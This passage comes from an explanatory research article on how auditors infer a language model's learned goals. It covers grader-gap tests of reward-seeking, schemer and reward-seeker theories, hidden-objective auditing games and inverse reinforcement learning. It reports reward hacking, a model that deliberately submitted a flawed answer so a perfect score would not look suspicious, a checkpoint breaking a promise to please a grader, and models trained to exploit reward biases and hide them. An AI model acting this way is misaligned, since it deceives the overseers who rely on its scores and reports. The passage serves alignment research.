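The documents never mention editing tests, so a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to write more list comprehensions. The larger gap in gpt-oss-120b suggests that training on one kind of cheating made it more responsive to graders in general. The change in Kimi K2.5 is much less certain. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one finetune five times on a smaller model, with largely overlapping documents, the final rates differed by up to 4 points, so Kimi's 7-point gap is not far above chance variation.

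The comparison is partly circular as a validation, because if the gap had not grown, the researchers could have concluded either that the method had failed or that the reward hackers had learned only narrow tricks. Some independent support comes from Redwood Research's staff, who had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.

### Following a grader without scoring well

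A model can have a large grader gap without being near-optimal for its reward. The grader in the documents was fictional, and nobody computed a score from it. A model with a gap of 100 points would use list comprehensions whenever it predicted that the grader would favor them, but its programs might still fail every test. The reverse is also possible, since the CoinRun agent was near-optimal for its reward in training and had no apparent need to represent a grader.

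Attention to oversight can lower a model's score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case reported by the AI company Anthropic, in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a flawed solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, attention to the grader seems to have helped. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

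The o3 results also come only from intermediate checkpoints of one training run, not from the o3 that OpenAI released, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Finetuning may have changed the models in ways unrelated to the beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the original and finetuned models on unrelated requests.

The documents about the grader may also be more convincing than the others, which would make every gap too large. Højmark and colleagues reply that this cannot explain a change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. That is true only if all the checkpoints respond to the documents equally strongly, since a checkpoint that recalls them more often would also show more of any bias in them.

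### Whether reward becomes a goal

Even a perfect measure of reward-seeking would leave open what a model ultimately cares about. Alignment researchers have argued about this for years, and one influential argument, published on a web forum in 2022, holds that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal. It starts from how reinforcement learning works. In the simplest version, after the model takes an action a, the computer changes the network's weights by

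step size × G × ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the model gave to that action, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. G is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones usually counting for less. It determines how strongly training reinforces the action, but the network does not need to receive G as an input or represent it.

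If a model can reach the same correct program by reasoning about the user or about the grader, both lines of reasoning earn the same return, and training reinforces whichever one the model used. On this view, reinforcement learning does not produce reward maximisers by definition. Whether it ever does is an empirical question, and in 2022 the argument's proponent expected that it mostly would not.

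In December 2025 the same researcher argued that the spread of reward hacking does not refute the earlier claim, because people use the phrase for two different things. One is finding a solution the developers did not intend, such as writing the expected answers into a program. The other is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by searching for inputs that maximize the reward model's score. Nearly everything observed so far is of the first kind. In an Anthropic experiment that led a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

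That figure is evidence about tampering, but a model may pursue a high grade without interfering with the program that computes it, just as most students who care about their marks don't break into the school's records. The researcher conceded that nobody had yet tested this milder form of reward optimisation, and that a model's written reasoning can reflect several motives even when it mentions reward.

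In the reply, the researcher also withdrew part of the original 2022 case, which held that a system could hardly adopt reward as its main goal early in training, before it knew what reward was. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about them can occur from the start, and training can reinforce those thoughts. The researcher now considers reward optimisation more likely, but still predicts that it will not arise unless someone tries to produce it.

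### Several motivations with the same score

A different approach, the behavioral selection model, treats motivations as competitors in a process of selection. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* summarises the model and extends it. The model is a causal graph, which starts with the actions that a motivation leads to and follows their consequences. In simplified form it is a chain:

actions → results of the task → reward → reinforcement → influence on the deployed model → long-term power

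A motivation is "fit" to the extent that the actions it leads to cause training to preserve it, so that it influences the model people eventually use. Motivations can aim at different steps in this causal chain and still lead to the same actions in training.

| Motivation | What it aims at | Likely response to learning that the grader and the developer disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | What the developer wants | Follows the developer |
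| A bundle of habits and small aims | Early links, such as passing tests | Mostly carries on as before |
| Reward-seeking | Reward for the current task | Follows the grader |
| Scheming | Power after training | Follows the grader for as long as this helps it to remain in use |

A model with any of the last three motivations can earn the maximum reward, and would cheat where cheating earns more reward. A model with the intended motivation can do as well only if the reward never favours a shortcut. A high training score therefore cannot show which of the three a model has, just as it could not show whether the CoinRun agent was after the coin.

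When several aims earn the same reward, something else must determine which one the model learns. Redwood Research argues that a single aim that applies everywhere has an advantage over a bundle of habits, because training reinforces it in more situations. A schemer also has such an aim, but it must work out that pleasing the grader serves its long-term plans. If that extra reasoning never affects its behaviour in training, the reasoning may disappear and leave a simpler reward-seeker. These are plausible guesses about how networks learn rather than measured results.

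Reward is only one of several possible aims near the middle of the chain. A model could instead care about the return on each action, or about being deployed, even if that means getting less reward. When training gives a single reward at the end of a task, a model that seeks return on each action behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the whole task. The difference could matter later, because a model that cares only about one action at a time has less reason to coordinate its actions across a long plan.

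### What the o3 experiment changes in this dispute

The grader-gap experiment provides the kind of data that was missing in December 2025, because it set the grader's preferences against someone else's without involving reward tampering. Its clearest implication is that the late o3 checkpoints were not just acting on fixed habits. A habit acquired in training would not normally adapt to an invented preference for single quotes, and it would not make a model keep or break a promise depending on what the grader supposedly rewards.

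The experiment can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition covers both a model that values approval for itself and one that uses approval to reach something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research proposes telling them apart by offering a model real control over its own training in an isolated setting and being honest about the offer. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, while a schemer should hold back to avoid exposing itself. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model with experience of evaluations has good reason to doubt it.

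People who doubt that reward becomes a model's goal can accept the o3 results and still defend their main prediction. The checkpoints responded to descriptions of what a grader likes, which does not show that they cared about the reward signal for its own sake or above everything else. Another researcher had already suggested that models like o3 want to "solve the task", but understand the task as something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Such a model would adjust its code to suit a grader but would not necessarily take control of the reward if it could.

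Another possible explanation is that the model wants to write good code and regards the grader as an expert. According to one of the documents, graders treat list comprehensions as a sign of expertise in Python. A model that trusted the grader's judgement more than the users' would have a positive gap without caring about reward. The broken promises are harder to explain this way, since breaking a promise does not make a program better. In one of those transcripts, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership objects to lying, reasoned about how its answer would be graded, and then decided to make the promise and break it.

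Researchers also disagree about how far the results apply to everyday use. One regular user of GPT-5.6 Sol reports that it almost never cheats on his ordinary programming work, although METR found a lot of cheating in its tests. He suggests that models pursue reward flexibly when a task looks like a graded exercise, and otherwise show only leftover habits, such as phrases they keep using after a user objects. A defender of the experiment replied that many people see models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary programming work. After a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents and the AI company Hugging Face, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how their evaluation was scored. That is compatible with both positions, because the agents were being evaluated.

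The user accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants in some settings, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input rather than a fixed trait. The two sides disagree mostly about how common those inputs are. Measuring the grader gap on one set of programming requests, worded first as a scored exercise and then as a message from a colleague, would show how much the appearance of a test contributes to the gap.

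## A model trained to have a hidden objective that auditors must find

Nobody can check the conclusions about o3 against a known answer, because nobody knows what goal, if any, its training produced. Researchers can get closer to a known answer by training a model towards an objective they have chosen and teaching it to keep that objective secret, then asking other people to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and three of their four teams of auditors found the objective. However, this kind of test compares the auditors' answers with the objective the developers trained for, and the model may have learned something else.

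### Planting the objective

The hidden objective was to exploit the biases of reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Both versions went through three stages.

In the first stage, researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to answers that, for example, mention a country's population in brackets, write numbers with needless decimals, recommend films or urge people to vote.

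The second stage taught the model to act on this knowledge. Marks and colleagues used reinforcement learning and also trained the model to imitate sample answers, while the replication used DPO. Sheshadri and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many relevant biases each exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest.

In the third stage, an automated interrogator tried to make the model reveal its objective, and further DPO trained the model to prefer answers that kept the objective secret. Secrecy also serves the planted objective, because one of the 52 supposed biases is an extremely low score for any answer admitting that flaws in preference tuning affect a model's behaviour.

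Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of the second stage and removed every training example where one of them was relevant. The model had read about these five, but training had never rewarded it for exploiting them. In tests with 100 prompts per bias, DPO increased exploitation of both the held-out biases and those used in training.

The model also exploits the five biases left out of the second stage, which is the best evidence that it learned more than a list of habits. A list of 46 habits fits the second stage as well as the goal of pleasing the reward model does, but unlike the goal, it doesn't predict that the model will exploit the other five. A third hypothesis also fits: the model inserts any odd feature the documents mention, whatever its effect on the score. Documents about a feature that reward models supposedly penalize would distinguish this hypothesis from the goal,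 because a model that aims for a high score should avoid the feature, while one that copies odd features should include it.

The replication also shows how an attempt to plant an objective can fail. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers, without DPO, it did not generalise to the held-out biases. An auditor who named the planted objective for that model would have been scored as correct, even though the model may have learned only habits rather than the objective.

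### How often auditors succeed

Three successes out of four is a small sample, and the methods depended on details of the training. One audit used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features) that had itself been exposed to the invented documents. Two other methods made the model write in a role other than the assistant's. It revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour. In the replication, both methods revealed almost nothing once the model had gone through secrecy training.

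AI systems can also act as auditors, which allows many more trials. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat access and tools for data analysis and interpretability. The agent solved Marks and colleagues' auditing game in 13% of runs, but it tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

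The largest collection with published success rates for such agents is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They cover 14 behaviours, each trained in four ways that combine one of two kinds of training data (sample conversations or documents describing the behaviour) with one of two kinds of secrecy training. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each run, and another model counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

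| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Varied plain-text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts for the model to answer in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Varied opening words that the model's replies had to start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Replies produced while steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

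In the three best configurations, a helper model wrote the varied inputs. When the agent had to write its own, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, it never tried it.

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered it, but when the model had to write user messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

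The way developers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all configurations, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These rates don't measure how often an audit finds a learned goal. Several of the behaviours, such as flattery or growing more cheerful as a conversation continues, are closer to mannerisms than goals. The agent also knew there was something to find, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not. A stronger agent might do better than Haiku, and allowing only one guess would lower the rates.

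### Planted objectives and ordinary training

The objective that Marks and colleagues planted is realistic in that ordinary chat models also exploit flaws in their reward, as the flattering GPT-4o update did. The training method is less realistic, because their model read documents that described its objective. It could therefore describe the objective when questioned, until secrecy training stopped it. A model that learns to exploit a reward's flaws from the reward alone may have no such description to repeat. In AuditBench, models trained on documents did reveal their behaviour more readily than those trained on conversations.

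Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief training on a single behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, so the behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges diffusely. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested a related worry on 61 small model organisms (models deliberately trained to show a behaviour that researchers want to study) made with seven techniques. Mixing the data that taught the behaviour into normal preference tuning, instead of adding it afterwards, often made the behaviour harder to detect from internal activity. Ease of detection still varied widely among models that showed the behaviour equally strongly.

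Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which makes the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models from *Pando* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which each model follows a hidden decision rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality had dropped to 86% of the original model's. They had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and some gave no reasons even when asked to explain a decision.

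Wang and colleagues retrained models on the same rules with DPO, which restored much of the lost ability. Where general ability recovered most, the logit lens also improved most at helping an auditor identify the rule. This interpretability tool shows which words a model's intermediate activity already points towards. The relationship is a correlation, and it was less clear for the other tools they tried.

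It still weakens an argument made for *Pando*, that methods which struggle on such simple planted rules are unlikely to cope with real audits, because some of the struggle may come from the damage. Narrow training can make a planted model easier to interpret, and crude training can make it harder, so success rates on planted objectives are neither an upper nor a lower limit on what auditors would achieve with an ordinary model.

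### Why behaviour fits many goals

Even a perfect record of what a model does would not determine its goal. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. For a reward that depends only on the agent's situation, the condition is that in every situation s, the chosen action leads on average to situations at least as valuable as any other action a would:

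Σ P(s′ | s, chosen action) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, whatever happens. If each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before, V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, in every situation. Both sides of the condition are then 10 for every action, so every policy, including one that acts at random, is optimal for a constant reward.

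An observer can exclude constant rewards by looking for the reward under which the agent's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Watching the agent in many environments narrows the choice further if the agent is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is worse when the observer doesn't know how competent the agent is. They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour.

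A simple example shows the difficulty. A machine has two buttons, a green one that lights a lamp and a red one that leaves the room dark, and it always presses the green one.

| Explanation | Reward for light | Reward for dark | How it chooses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, wants light | 1 | −1 | Highest reward | 0 |
| Anti-competent, wants dark | −1 | 1 | Lowest reward | 2 |
| Indifferent, with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Always green | 0 |

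Suppose the experimenters swap the wires and tell each machine. The first machine switches to red, which now lights the lamp. The second also switches to red, because it seeks the lowest reward and light has the lowest reward on its scale. The third keeps pressing green out of habit. The swap therefore distinguishes the third machine from the other two, but no further situation can distinguish the first from the second, because picking the lowest value of −R is the same as picking the highest value of R. Yet the first machine is perfectly optimal for its goal, while the second is as far from optimal as possible.

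The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the machine achieve its goal. A helper who cannot tell which goal the machine has could toss a coin between light and dark, and would lose 1 point on average either way, half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the maximum when every reward remains possible.

Milder versions of the problem are common, though nobody seriously proposes that a trained model is perfectly anti-competent. The CoinRun agent's goal may be to reach the end of the level, which it does well, or its goal may be to get the coin, which it fails to recognise anywhere but at the end. Attributing its behaviour to a wrong goal assumes that it kept its abilities when the level changed.

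### Why the simplest explanation may not help

A natural response is to prefer the simplest combination of goal and planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

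- a reward of zero, with a planner that always produces the observed behaviour;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward;
- the same reward with its sign reversed, with a planner that picks the lowest.

Each is only a few lines longer than a description of the behaviour. Reversing the signs of a sensible goal and its planner also takes only a few lines, so we can't use simplicity to tell the two lamp machines apart either.

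Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account of a person is longer than the absurd ones, because it must also specify how biased the person is in each situation. They offer this as a conjecture, and it may not hold for software. If a chess program consists of a search procedure and the aim of winning, the sensible account is about as short as any other, so its length gives no reason to prefer it. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account has the shortest description.

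They conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

### What gives a claim about a learned goal content

Calling a model "near-optimal for its learned goal" is uninformative if the goal is fitted to its behaviour afterwards. For example, a reward function that gives 1 for whatever a system does makes every system optimal, including a broken one that prints the same word forever.

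The claim becomes testable when the auditor commits to a goal first and then uses it to predict behaviour in new situations. *Pando* scores auditors this way. The auditors see some of a model's decisions about inputs with ten named fields, along with the output of an interpretability tool, and must predict its decisions on inputs they haven't seen. They could predict all of these decisions from the correct rule, but a copy of the recorded decisions wouldn't help. The five held-out biases tested the hypothesis of a reward-pleasing goal in the same way.

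Interventions can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour in all ordinary cases. If engineers could replace the lamp machine's method of choosing with one that picks the highest reward, the machine would keep the lamp on if its goal were light and turn it off if its goal were darkness. Researchers can more easily change what a language model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and see whether its behaviour changes as the supposed goal predicts.

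Evidence from inside the network can also support a claim about a goal. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active on the invented documents and also when the model mentioned populations, used needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. One mechanism behind all these behaviours fits a shared objective better than dozens of separate habits. However, the feature also responded to chemistry terms in the original Llama model, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not report what happens when it is suppressed. The case for a shared objective would be much stronger if suppressing the feature stopped the model from exploiting every bias, including the held-out ones.

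Internal evidence also needs interpretation, because a high number inside a network can represent either a good action or a bad one. Training sometimes determines which. The CoinRun critic learned to predict reward, so a high estimate from it means higher predicted reward, but there is no such guarantee for a feature found in a language model.

### Recovering rewards from language models

Inverse reinforcement learning on language models usually avoids the problem of unknown competence by assuming a rule for how the model chooses. *IR³* (2026), for example, assumes that the tuned model's probabilities match the formula for the optimal model in preference tuning. The ratio of the tuned to the original probabilities then determines the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt.

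Under this assumption, the model always comes out as optimal for the inferred reward. In the earlier example of two answers, the reference model gave the better answer 20% of the time, the true rewards differed by 1, and β was 0.5. The partly tuned model gave the better answer 50% of the time and had a gap of 0.023. An observer who assumed that this model was optimal would infer a reward difference of

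0.5 × [log(0.5/0.2) − log(0.5/0.8)] = 0.69

The model's gap for that inferred reward is exactly zero. The method has turned incomplete tuning into a weaker preference.

The published accuracy figures come from experiments in which researchers knew the reward used in training. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small Pythia models to avoid toxic language, then used the widest-margin method to infer a reward from each. On 500 labelled sentences, half of them toxic, the inferred reward classified 84.2% correctly for the 70-million-parameter model and 88.5% for the 410-million-parameter model.

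This accuracy measures how well an inferred reward detects toxicity, not how well it matches the reward used in training. Both inferred rewards classified the sentences slightly better than the true reward did, so neither was an exact copy of it. Over 60 rounds of fitting, Joselowitz and colleagues also obtained several rewards that did about equally well but scored sentences differently. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among the candidates, but it is a limitation for an auditor who wants to know which reward the model learned.

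They also used the inferred rewards to tune new models. For the smaller model, the true reward had lowered the probability of producing toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7%, and the inferred reward lowered it to 6.2%. The larger model is a weaker test because even the true reward had lowered its probability only from 23.7% to 22.2%, compared with 22.3% for the inferred reward.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) addressed the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They took pairs of answers, one from a tuned model and one from the original, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to work out how plausible each reward was. For models tuned to be helpful, the inferred reward scored the tuned model's answer higher in 72.5% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 72.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with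 the 50% expected from guessing.

The distribution narrowed over five rounds of data, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. It shrank only among the rewards they allowed, weighted sums of fixed text features, and only if the model tends to prefer answers with higher rewards. More data will usually narrow such a distribution even if the true reward is not among the candidates. If the calculation were exact, dividing the same data into rounds would not change the result, so the much narrower distribution they report for the five-round method must come from extra data or from their approximation.

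Their retraining test is more informative because it used the inferred reward to produce new behaviour. A model tuned on the first-round reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, off-topic fragments. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and the text stayed fluent. The first-round reward had looked reasonable as a description of the tuned model's answers, and its faults became obvious only when another model optimised it.
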